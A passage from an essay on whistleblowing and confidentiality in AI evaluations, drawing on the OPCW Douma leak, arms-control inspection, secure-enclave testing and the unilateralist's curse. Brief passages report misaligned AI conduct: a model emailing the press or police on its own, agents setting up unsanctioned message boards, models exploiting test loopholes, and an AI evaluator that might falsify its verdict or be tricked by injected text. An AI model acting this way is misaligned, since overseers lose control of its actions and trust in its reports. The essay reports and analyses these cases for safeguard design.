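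The findings about Henderson are serious. He had played a minor supporting role and was never formally a member of the mission. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He then recruited university professors, misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing some of its most sensitive material. He later obtained written authorisation, but from an official who did not know about the leader's instruction. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

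The case against Whelan was weaker. The inquiry found that he had discussed highly classified information with staff who had no need to know it, including after he left. It also cited his letter to the Director-General as evidence that he wanted to keep influencing the investigation. That is a poor reason to criticise an inspector, since a private letter to the head of the organisation is about as confidential as a complaint can be. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to conclude that either man had sent the engineering assessment to the website.

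The OPCW replied that both inspectors had missed most of the work. It said the mission had done most of its analysis in the last seven months, when it also consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who used computer models. Arias told member states that the two inspectors "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence."

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that Henderson knew more than the mission because he had been to Douma. An outsider can check an engineering calculation without visiting the site, although *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) asked why the OPCW had relied on experts who had never been there. The OPCW also said, less convincingly, that Henderson's assessment was about who was responsible, which the mission could not consider, and told him to give it to a new team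 that would identify perpetrators. The mission had itself hired a ballistics expert, so it evidently thought that how the cylinders had arrived was part of its job.

Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies and ruled in his favour in late 2025. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal set aside the disciplinary decisions because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. The tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma. According to Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, a repost of an article sympathetic to Whelan, the OPCW acknowledged during the case that it had withheld the toxicologists' input and the fact that it had consulted them.

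### Who was right about the attack?

In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the Douma attack. The team had investigated for two years without cooperation from Syria or Russia, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. It tested several theories that Russia supported, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, but could not substantiate them.

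Since Assad's government fell in December 2024, more evidence against the staging theory has come from outside the OPCW. This matters because the inspectors' supporters could object that the OPCW was again judging its own work. Two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded said that Assad's government had coerced them into giving false testimony to international investigators (Abou Rahal, 2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*). Hassan Diab, who was 11 when Russia flew him to The Hague to deny the attack, has said that he was forced to lie, according to *Now and Then* (Lucas, 2026). More evidence may follow, because Syria's new government has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*).

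Henderson's conclusion about the cylinders therefore looks wrong. Whelan's complaint about the toxicologists could still be justified, since an organisation can reach the right conclusion and still leave out expert advice against it. Whelan says his first letter to Arias was about bias in the investigation and did not necessarily dispute that a chemical attack had happened. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) found that the documents disproved the wider accusation that the OPCW had doctored the draft report, but confirmed a dispute with one member of staff.

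### Did the leak help?

The leak showed member states and the public an engineering argument that the final report had ignored, and put pressure on the OPCW to explain why it preferred other experts. The leak did not change the finding. The acknowledgement about the toxicologists came out in the tribunal case, and the attribution team would probably have tested the staging theories anyway, because Russia had promoted them from the beginning.

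The dispute harmed both the inspectors and the OPCW. The OPCW suspended Henderson shortly before his contract ended and escorted him out of the building, and it barred Whelan from working there again. Russia and Syria could now quote a former inspector. Russia may have had the assessment before the public did, because on 26 April 2019 it sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. Some critics treated the affair as grounds to reject much more than the Douma report. *How the OPCW’s investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* demanded an independent re-examination of every chemical attack the OPCW had investigated in Syria.

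The leak also seems to have made the organisation more secretive. After the inquiry, the OPCW introduced extra confidentiality training and annual staff declarations, and began considering further secrecy obligations. None of the measures in its report gave dissenting inspectors a better way to be heard.

A proper internal route for dissent probably would not have changed the conclusion about Douma, but it might have prevented much of the dispute. The OPCW could have shown Henderson's calculations to its three experts, let him respond to theirs, and published the disagreement alongside the final report. Russia would have quoted the dissent, but readers could have found the response to it in the same publication. Henderson finished his assessment only two days before publication, so he would have had to finish sooner or the OPCW would have had to delay the report.

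The person hearing the complaint would also have needed access to the whole file and some independence from Arias. Staff could see only what they needed for their work, so neither inspector could check whether later evidence had answered his objections. The OPCW then criticised both for not knowing about that evidence. The employee with the pathogen finding could face the same difficulty if the developer changed its safeguards after the test.

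It is less clear whether either man would have accepted the result. Henderson had already ignored one direct instruction. Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report, but later objected to how the OPCW had produced it.

### Citizens as inspectors

In the late 1950s, disarmament researchers began to discuss "inspection by the people", an idea that Seymour Melman of Columbia University included in the 1958 book *Inspection for Disarmament*. Hiding a weapons programme requires many scientists, engineers and workers to stay silent, so a treaty could encourage them to report violations to an international inspectorate. After the Cold War, the physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea as "societal verification" and wanted national laws to make reporting both a right and a duty.

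The obvious objection to relying on insiders to report violations to inspectors was that it would work far better in an open society than in a police state. A Soviet engineer who contacted foreign inspectors could expect a treason charge. Even after the Soviet collapse, Russia arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 for revealing that it was still developing new nerve agents, though it dropped the case in 1994.

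Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection rules would protect an informant from their own government. The United States did offer some people refuge through a 1949 law that let it admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists.

### Two proposals for AI treaties

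*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to large AI projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A state that secretly broke an agreement might need many such people to stay quiet.

Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between these employees and the other side's inspectors. Because a state might watch its employees or tamper with their computers, the meetings would take place in a building the inspectors had secured. To make whistleblowers hard to pick out, the company would have to send relevant staff there periodically, whether or not they had anything to report, and every visit could last the same length of time.

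Employees might not know that their employer had lied to the inspectors, so the proposal includes a way for them to check. The company would load its declarations onto a computer in a supervised room. The employee would read the relevant ones while a representative of each side stood where neither could see the screen. The inspectors could take away only a hash, a short digital fingerprint, to confirm that the company had made the same declarations elsewhere.

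The two sides would also agree beforehand on what employees could reveal. Employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and give inspectors enough information to investigate, but could not hand over models, data or code. The sides could also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, so that employees could tell their company if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all this "unclear". A state could involve only a few loyal people in a violation, or send impostors to the meetings. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, too many to interview. AI systems are also taking over human work, so a secret project may need fewer and fewer people. That concern has grown since 2025 because AI now writes most of the leading developers' code.

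Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Their treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Anyone with credible evidence of a violation, or of another activity that seriously risked human extinction, could take it to the coalition or a member state. Any non-disclosure agreement preventing this would be "void and unenforceable". Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison whistleblowers, and would have to offer them and their families asylum.

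The draft has two weaknesses. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, but each researcher's home state could oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct", and few people would accuse their government in front of its own officials. The draft also requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but another clause requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Unless the protection clause takes priority, a Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese violation could be identified to the Chinese government.

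### An inspector who leaks and an employee who reports

Both proposals rely mainly on employees of the inspected side telling inspectors something that their state has already agreed inspectors may know. If the report is true, the inspectorate learns about a violation and the state loses only a secret it had promised not to keep, but the employee faces most of the danger.

States admit inspectors on the understanding that inspectors will not disclose information outside the inspectorate. A leak breaks that understanding and may make other states less cooperative, even if it exposes real wrongdoing. Inspectors also usually have less need to leak, because their job is to report violations to the inspectorate. The hard case is when the inspectorate itself suppresses a finding, as Whelan believed the OPCW had done.

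Like an arms inspector, the employee in the pathogen case is an outsider who was let in under a promise of secrecy. But an inspector's findings go to an organisation that answers to governments, while the employee's organisation is bound mainly by its contract with the developer. Telling a government institute would therefore do less damage to the system than the Douma leak did, even if it broke the same kind of promise.

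Scher and colleagues define a whistleblower broadly enough to include the employee, and their ban on restrictive contracts would apply to the evaluation agreement. But the protection would still depend on what the employee had found. A model that helped someone make a pathogen might not violate a treaty about superintelligence, and an outbreak could kill millions of people without threatening human extinction.

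## Can secure computing remove the human channel?

The Douma dispute depended on people who had seen evidence that the final report left out. In an AI evaluation, a secure enclave that outputs only a verdict can keep most of the evidence hidden from everyone, which leaves an evaluator with much less to disclose. But a verdict can't affect a release unless somebody learns it, and that person can repeat it.

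### How a confidential evaluation works

Suppose the evaluation organisation in the hypothetical case has a set of secret questions about pathogens, and the developer has an unreleased model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for running the questions on the model without either side handing over its secrets.

One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. Both sides then ask the chip for an attestation. The chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of software it has loaded, and signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to trust. Each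 also supplies a random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

The two sides can exchange a mock model and mock questions, which contain no secrets, so that each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real code, model weights and questions through encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. It sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it, and the two sides then shut the enclave down.

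The code enforces part of the release policy. If the program can output only one of four verdicts, nobody can later obtain the transcript by changing their mind or copying a file. To get it, they would have to persuade both sides to run a different program.

Each side's code may itself contain trade secrets, which makes it harder to approve. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

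Google DeepMind tried the procedure in 2026 with its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own questions. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and check the attestation. Google had the modest aim of showing that its model could not have seen the questions in advance, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explained in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

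*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for regulators. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test, and the developer sees neither its code nor its questions. The enclave produces a single overall score, signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, and posts it to a public log. People who later use the model in another enclave can check that it is the one that received the score.

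Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model at fewer than two tokens a second, about a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary graphics chip. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still said that testing the most advanced models this way would need large gains in efficiency. In June, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain had examined the inner workings of a 744-billion-parameter model in an enclave, at an overhead of 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the enclave, but they published the timings behind the overhead figure.

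Participants spent most of a 2024 rehearsal of the procedure preparing and approving the computation. The non-profit OpenMined ran the rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test.

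Researchers keep finding ways to attack enclaves, so the secrecy and the signatures are only as reliable as the chip, its manufacturer and the software around it.

### The light on the warhead detector

Arms-control researchers had already built something similar for nuclear weapons. Inspectors may want to confirm that an object contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed measurement could reveal how a state builds its warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the two countries' work on an information barrier, which compares a sensitive measurement with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only an unclassified result.

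Their device used a gamma-ray detector to estimate the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. A state might want to keep the exact ratio secret, so the device reported only whether the ratio was above an agreed threshold. In an early exercise, which used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, inspectors saw a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was not, according to Hoibraten (2011).

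Both countries had to trust the device, so they agreed on a design and each built a prototype. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. In 2015 they still called it a research tool and expected it to be challenging to use in real inspections.

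Two of the problems they identified also apply to AI. Inspectors need a way to confirm that the object in front of the detector is the warhead the host says it is. Similarly, a developer could put a weaker model in the enclave than the one it plans to release. The public log that Schnabl and colleagues propose would help, because users could compare the hash of the released model with that of the tested one.

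Results are also hard to interpret without the data behind them. An inspector who sees only a red light can't tell whether the host has cheated or the detector has given a false alarm. METR roughly halved its first estimate for GPT-5.4 after reviewers found that the model had exploited loopholes in the tests. If an enclave had shown METR only the score, METR might have published the higher figure.

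### How much information gets out?

An output from a program with k possible outputs carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A verdict with four possible values therefore carries at most two bits. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 questions for each test, and a count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries at most about nine bits. Over n runs, there are kⁿ possible combinations of outputs, so the runs together carry at most n × log₂(k) bits.

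| What leaves the enclave | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four verdicts | 4 | 2 bits |
| A score out of 500 | 501 | about 9 bits |
| Ten scores out of 500 | 501¹⁰ | about 90 bits |
| A written answer of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 16,600 bits |

A crash also counts as an output if the recipient can see it. Four verdicts plus "no result" make five possible values, or about 2.3 bits, and the time the test takes could reveal a little more.

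These limits protect long secrets well. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't fit in two bits. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 12 trillion bits, so if each run revealed only a score out of 500, stealing the model would take more than a trillion runs.

Short secrets are easier to steal. A dishonest evaluator could write a test program that ignores the model's answers and encodes secret data in the "score" instead. Fifteen runs would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of runs, and someone has to check how the program calculates its score. Under *Attestable Audits*, the developer can't see the test code, so it would have to rely on the regulator to check.

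### When one bit is the secret

Counting bits shows how many different messages could get out, but not how much any of them matters. The employee in the hypothetical case wants to disclose that the model failed the pathogen test, which takes one bit.

It could also be what an attacker wants to know. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI Agreements* that just learning that something is possible can be valuable. In their example, if the United States had announced during the Manhattan Project that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction, without saying how, the news would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

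The one-bit limit is also an average over all possible results, and a rare result carries more information than a common one. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, the test flags 67. A fail would carry about 3.9 bits and a pass only about 0.1, for an average of about 0.35 bits per test. Most verdicts would not be worth leaking, but the test is useful only if the enclave also reports the rare fail.

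### Who still knows something?

The people who wrote the test know the questions and what counts as a fail. They don't learn the model's answers from the enclave, but they could ask the public version the same questions after its release. MLCommons had outside suppliers write its questions under strict non-disclosure terms, and did not share the questions broadly even with its own working groups.

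The operators know when a test ran and how long it took. The engineers who approved the code also know which verdicts were possible. If the developer postpones a release the day after a test, any of them could guess the result.

The recipients know the verdict, and a verdict is useful only if at least one of them can act on it. The two sides could connect the enclave to the release system so that a fail automatically blocks the launch, but the staff preparing the launch would notice that it had stopped.

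The developer's staff may know the most, because they have the model and can test it themselves, regardless of what the enclave conceals. In the hypothetical case, someone on the safety team may have found the same problem weeks earlier.

Google's pilot did very little to restrict what the evaluators knew. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google saw neither the questions nor the responses. AVERI's staff, however, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. The human channel therefore stayed open, because an AVERI employee who found a dangerous answer would have had the transcript, while Google would not.

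Other designs would leave evaluators with less. In the table, "knowledge" means what a person could repeat from memory, "evidence" means something an outsider could check, and "documents" means records such as transcripts.

| Design | What the evaluator still knows | What the evaluator could show others | What the design takes from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2026 pilot | The questions and answers | The questions and answers | Nothing except access to the weights |
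| *Attestable Audits* | The overall score | A signed score, which is already public | Documents |
| Enclave with a private, signed verdict | The verdict | The signed verdict | Documents |
| Enclave with a private, unsigned verdict | The verdict | Nothing an outsider could check | Documents and evidence |
| Warhead information barrier | The colour of the light | Nothing an outsider could check | Documents and evidence |
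| Enclave that reports only to the developer | That a test took place | At most, proof that a test took place | Documents, evidence and knowledge of the result |

The last design comes closest to removing the human channel on the evaluator's side, but an evaluator who never learns the result can't tell the public anything useful about the model. *Attestable Audits* instead publishes the score, so nobody needs to leak it. A developer would probably accept publication more readily for a routine safety score than for a failed pathogen test.

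### Why a signature matters

If the employee leaked a signed verdict, a journalist could check the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and confirm that a particular program had produced a particular result on a particular model, without having to take the employee's word for it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use in court, where the operator of a self-driving car could prove after an accident that the model driving it had passed an audit.

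A signed verdict could be better evidence than a transcript. A chatbot transcript is easy to fake, but forging the signature would require breaking the enclave's security or obtaining the signing keys. The verdict also contains no instructions for making a pathogen, so leaking it would be much less dangerous than leaking the transcript.

The signed statement would not prove everything the employee wanted to show. It identifies the model and the test only by their hashes, so a journalist would need to connect them to a named product and to a test that experts take seriously. The developer could reply that it had since changed the model, or that the test was poor. If the attestation came from the developer's own service, as in Google's pilot, the developer would find it harder to dismiss a failing result, but readers would have more reason to doubt a passing one.

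Without a signature, the employee would be in a weaker position than an ordinary tester. A tester who has spent a week questioning a model can describe what they asked, what it answered and why the answers alarmed them. A journalist can check that account for inconsistencies, and another laboratory can try to reproduce the result. An employee who saw only the word "fail" has no such details. If people know that the enclave normally signs its verdicts, they may also wonder why this one has no signature.

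A developer that worries about leaks therefore has a reason to ask for unsigned verdicts. The enclave could instead authenticate each verdict with a secret key that it shares with the recipient. The recipient would know that the verdict was genuine, but could have produced an identical message with the same key, so the verdict would prove nothing to anyone else. The drawback is that the evaluator could not use it to prove its case to a regulator or a court.

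### Could an AI system replace the evaluator?

AVERI's staff had to read the answers in Google's pilot because somebody had to judge them. Schnabl and colleagues avoided this by choosing tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It is much harder to write a simple program that decides whether a long answer would help a novice grow a pathogen. An AI system inside the enclave could read the answer, ask the model further questions and output one of the four verdicts.

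Stephenson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. In their proposal, AI agents for the two sides meet in an enclave, where the seller's agent reveals the invention and the agents bargain over the price. The enclave releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes the session if they don't.

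This lets the buyer's agent look at the whole invention before deciding what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The buyer assumes it is a forklift and ends up with an elephant. A fixed list of pathogen questions can likewise miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about. An AI evaluator could follow up on an odd answer, much as METR's researcher found the monitoring flaw at Anthropic by probing the system.

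The agents can make mistakes, but in this setting a spending limit contains the damage. In one worked example, the buyer can still expect to profit with payment errors of up to 0.6, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. Without the limit, the expected profit disappears once errors reach 0.4. A safety verdict has no equivalent limit, so the loss could be enormous if the AI evaluator wrongly passes a model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen.

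An AI evaluator might also try to report a danger by itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had the necessary tools and was told to take initiative, it often acted boldly, sometimes emailing the press or the police. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions. The scenarios were artificial and the prompts encouraged the model to act, so the tests don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

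In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that it wanted Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", but asked it to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for the time being. Anthropic's reasons were that Claude's judgment was not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society had not prepared for AI systems that report people.

Instructions of this kind may not be enough, as OpenAI discovered when its agents set up unsanctioned message boards. An enclave provides a stronger barrier because the AI evaluator has no way to send an email. Unless the agreement gives it an emergency output, it can communicate only through its verdict. It could still misuse the verdict. If it objected to the developer's plans, for example, it could report that a model had failed when it had passed. The tested model might also include text in its answers that tricks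 the evaluator into passing it.

The AI evaluator would also depend on people to understand its situation. In the *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) experiment, the prompt for the seller's agent included an explanation of how an enclave protects secrets. An AI evaluator might similarly have to rely on its instructions to know who will receive its verdict and how they will use it, and whoever writes those instructions could mislead it.

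If the session were deleted, nobody could ask the AI evaluator to explain a fail that the developer disputed. The two sides could run the same evaluator on the same model again, which they could not do with a person, but the developer would have to agree to supply the model a second time.

Someone would still receive the verdict. If only the developer's head of safety received it, the person best placed to disclose a failing result would be an employee of the developer instead of an outside tester. In California, SB 53 would probably give that employee more legal protection than the tester, but the employee would also have more to lose inside the company by disclosing.

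## Should the human channel be removed?

The main reason to remove the human channel is that developers and rival states might otherwise refuse an evaluation. But if nobody outside the developer can speak about a result, the evaluation may do nothing to stop a dangerous release. On the whole, the arguments favour leaving evaluators with very little they could leak, while still letting them warn an authority in confidence.

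### Would anyone agree to an evaluation?

Arms control offers the best evidence that letting people in can wreck an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal, even though one would spare both the cost of an arms race.

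Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had concealed the programmes and also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt.

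Spies, whom Saddam feared, and evaluators with troubled consciences pose different risks, but whoever admits an outsider can't tell in advance which they are admitting. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture", and wants AI monitoring to show whether the inspected side is complying without exposing the surrounding secrets. The inspected side could then check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on.

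Keeping human inspectors but limiting what they can learn has worked at least once, in a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the two countries could not agree on inspections of missile factories until the Americans devised a sensor for one production site. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

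A simple inequality describes a developer's choice. It will accept a voluntary evaluation if

B > q × C

where B is the benefit of the evaluation to the developer, q is the probability that someone discloses a finding outside the release policy, and C is what the disclosure would cost the developer.

Suppose an evaluation is worth $20 million to a developer. A confidential report to a government institute would cost the developer $15 million in delays and staff time, while a public disclosure would cost $200 million. Suppose also, as in the table, that people would use the confidential route twice as often as the public one because it is safer for them.

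| Possible disclosure | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Does the developer take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $0 | Yes |
| Confidential report to an authority | 30% | $15 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Public disclosure | 15% | $200 million | $30 million | No |
| Report to an authority that leaks 40% of reports | 30% | $95 million on average | $28.5 million | No |

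The developer would accept the confidential channel even if a report were certain, because the evaluation's benefit to the developer exceeds the harm from a report. It would accept the public channel only if the probability of disclosure were below 10%.

But the authority must be able to keep secrets. With these figures, the developer would stay away if more than about a quarter of confidential reports became public. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Those states were informing on others, whereas a developer would be exposing itself, so the effect might be weaker for developers. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the best-informed states gain a subtle influence over the agency. A developer that supplied most of an institute's information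 might gain similar influence over it.

Some people will leak even if all disclosure is forbidden. If a ban left an 8% chance of a public leak, the expected cost to the developer would be $16 million. If a confidential channel attracted reports 30% of the time and cut the chance of a leak to 2%, the total expected cost would be $8.5 million. Whether such a channel would divert leakers is unknown, but if it did, a developer could be better off with one.

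A public channel would also tend to drive away the developers who most need testing. A developer confident in its model might put the chance of a damaging disclosure at 5%, for an expected cost of $10 million, and take part. One whose staff had already seen worrying results might put the chance at 40%, for an expected cost of $80 million, and refuse. The public might not notice, since METR's pilot let companies withdraw silently.

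These calculations support a narrow channel over a public one, but they don't show that having no channel is better still, because the benefit B depends partly on the channel. Customers and governments trust an evaluator partly because the evaluator could object if the developer hid something. If they know the evaluator can't object, a clean report will reassure them less and be worth less to the developer.

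Legislators can also make refusal expensive. If refusing cost this developer $50 million in penalties or lost contracts, it would accept even the public channel. Compulsory audits like those planned in Illinois therefore weaken the case for removing the human channel. Nobody can fine a major power for refusing to sign a treaty, so the case for removal remains much stronger between countries.

### Findings that no policy foresaw

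A release policy can cover only the kinds of finding its writers anticipated. If a model being tested for hacking ability produced unprompted instructions for making a pathogen, an enclave that could output only "pass" or "fail" on hacking could not report them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap, because it limits inspectors to passing on information pertinent to the agreement.

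It would help to add a verdict for "other serious danger" and let an AI evaluator inside the enclave use it. But the evaluator would have to recognise the danger, and someone outside would still need permission to ask what it had found. The technology also needs more work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that systems of this kind were one to four years away, while states could set up whistleblower programmes within a year.

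People can also reveal that someone has tampered with the technology. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. A state that wanted to exploit such a flaw would need people to find it, alter the hardware or slip a compromised design into a chip factory. Any of them might talk, so whistleblowers make the technical checks harder to evade.

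Some activities may leave nothing for a machine to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips for about half of the innovations behind two well-known models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the world's computer clusters of that size, and lists whistleblowers first among ways to uncover secret projects. Iraq, for example, concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

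But the son-in-law was an insider, as are most of the people Scher and Baker and colleagues have in mind. Their arguments support a channel for the developer's staff more directly than one for evaluators. A treaty could silence its inspectors completely and still encourage employees to come forward. Evaluators matter most when few insiders know about a danger, or when those who know are too loyal or too frightened to report it.

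### Twenty people and one secret

Even well-meaning people can disclose things they shouldn't. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known it before then, and each had kept it secret.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some action alone. Each estimates the value of the action, and some overestimate it. The person with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, so the group acts too often even if its members' estimates are right on average.

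If N people each have an independent probability p of wrongly disclosing a secret, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people know a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

One remedy is a quorum, a rule that several people must agree before anyone discloses. The probability that at least k of N people favour disclosure is the sum, for every i from k to N, of

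(number of ways to choose i people from N) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i)

The next table applies this to 20 people. The middle column shows a case where the secret should be kept, and each person has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to disclose it. The last column shows a case where disclosure would be right, and each person has a 30% chance of supporting it.

| People who must agree | Chance of a wrong disclosure | Chance of a right disclosure |
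|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 76% |

A three-person rule looks excellent. It prevents most of the mistakes and almost none of the justified disclosures.

The rule works much less well in a small team. Under confidentiality rules like METR's, perhaps four people would know about the pathogen finding. If three of the four had to agree, a justified disclosure would happen only about 8% of the time. The quorum would have to be smaller, or the team would have to tell more people, which might breach the confidentiality agreement.

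The figures in the table also hold only if people make their mistakes independently, and evaluators who rely on the same flawed test will tend to be wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test is badly flawed. If it is, each person has a 41% chance of wrongly wanting to disclose; if it isn't, the chance is 1%. The average is still 5%, but the three-person rule now permits a wrong disclosure about 10% of the time. Raising the quorum to five barely helps, because a flawed test misleads far more than five people. A second test with different questions would be a better safeguard than a larger quorum.

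Pressure can keep many people silent at once, even when disclosure is justified. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of supporting a justified disclosure from 30% to 10%, the three-person rule would lead to disclosure only 32% of the time, compared with 88% if one person's support were enough. Such shared caution is plausible after the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who can't consult each other should raise their own standard for acting. In one version of their model, each of four people able to act should do so only if their estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the error in such estimates. This advice is reasonable if the other three have stayed silent because they disagree, but poor if they agree and are afraid of losing their jobs.

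*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already suppress too much independent action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that outsiders might deserve a vote too. A commenter on the post offers a simpler explanation, that many of those colleagues were not neutral judges because they had taken part in what the papers revealed. A quorum of the developer's staff could lack neutrality for the same reason.

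In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong worries more about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

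The drug example suggests treating the two kinds of disclosure differently. If an evaluator reports the pathogen finding to a competent institute and is wrong, the institute can repeat the test and close the matter, so a quorum would add little except delay. An evaluator who posts the transcript online skips every later check, and nobody can undo the disclosure. A quorum is most useful in this second case, although three people's agreement would not make it safe to publish the recipe.

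A confidential channel can still attract too many false reports. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, feared that a government might flood inspectors with hoaxes to discredit them. He suggested punishing deliberate lies and ignoring anonymous reports, but ignoring anonymous reports would exclude many frightened people with real information. The problem should be smaller for evaluations, because the authority could confirm that someone had worked on one without revealing their name to the developer.

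### Who decides if individuals cannot?

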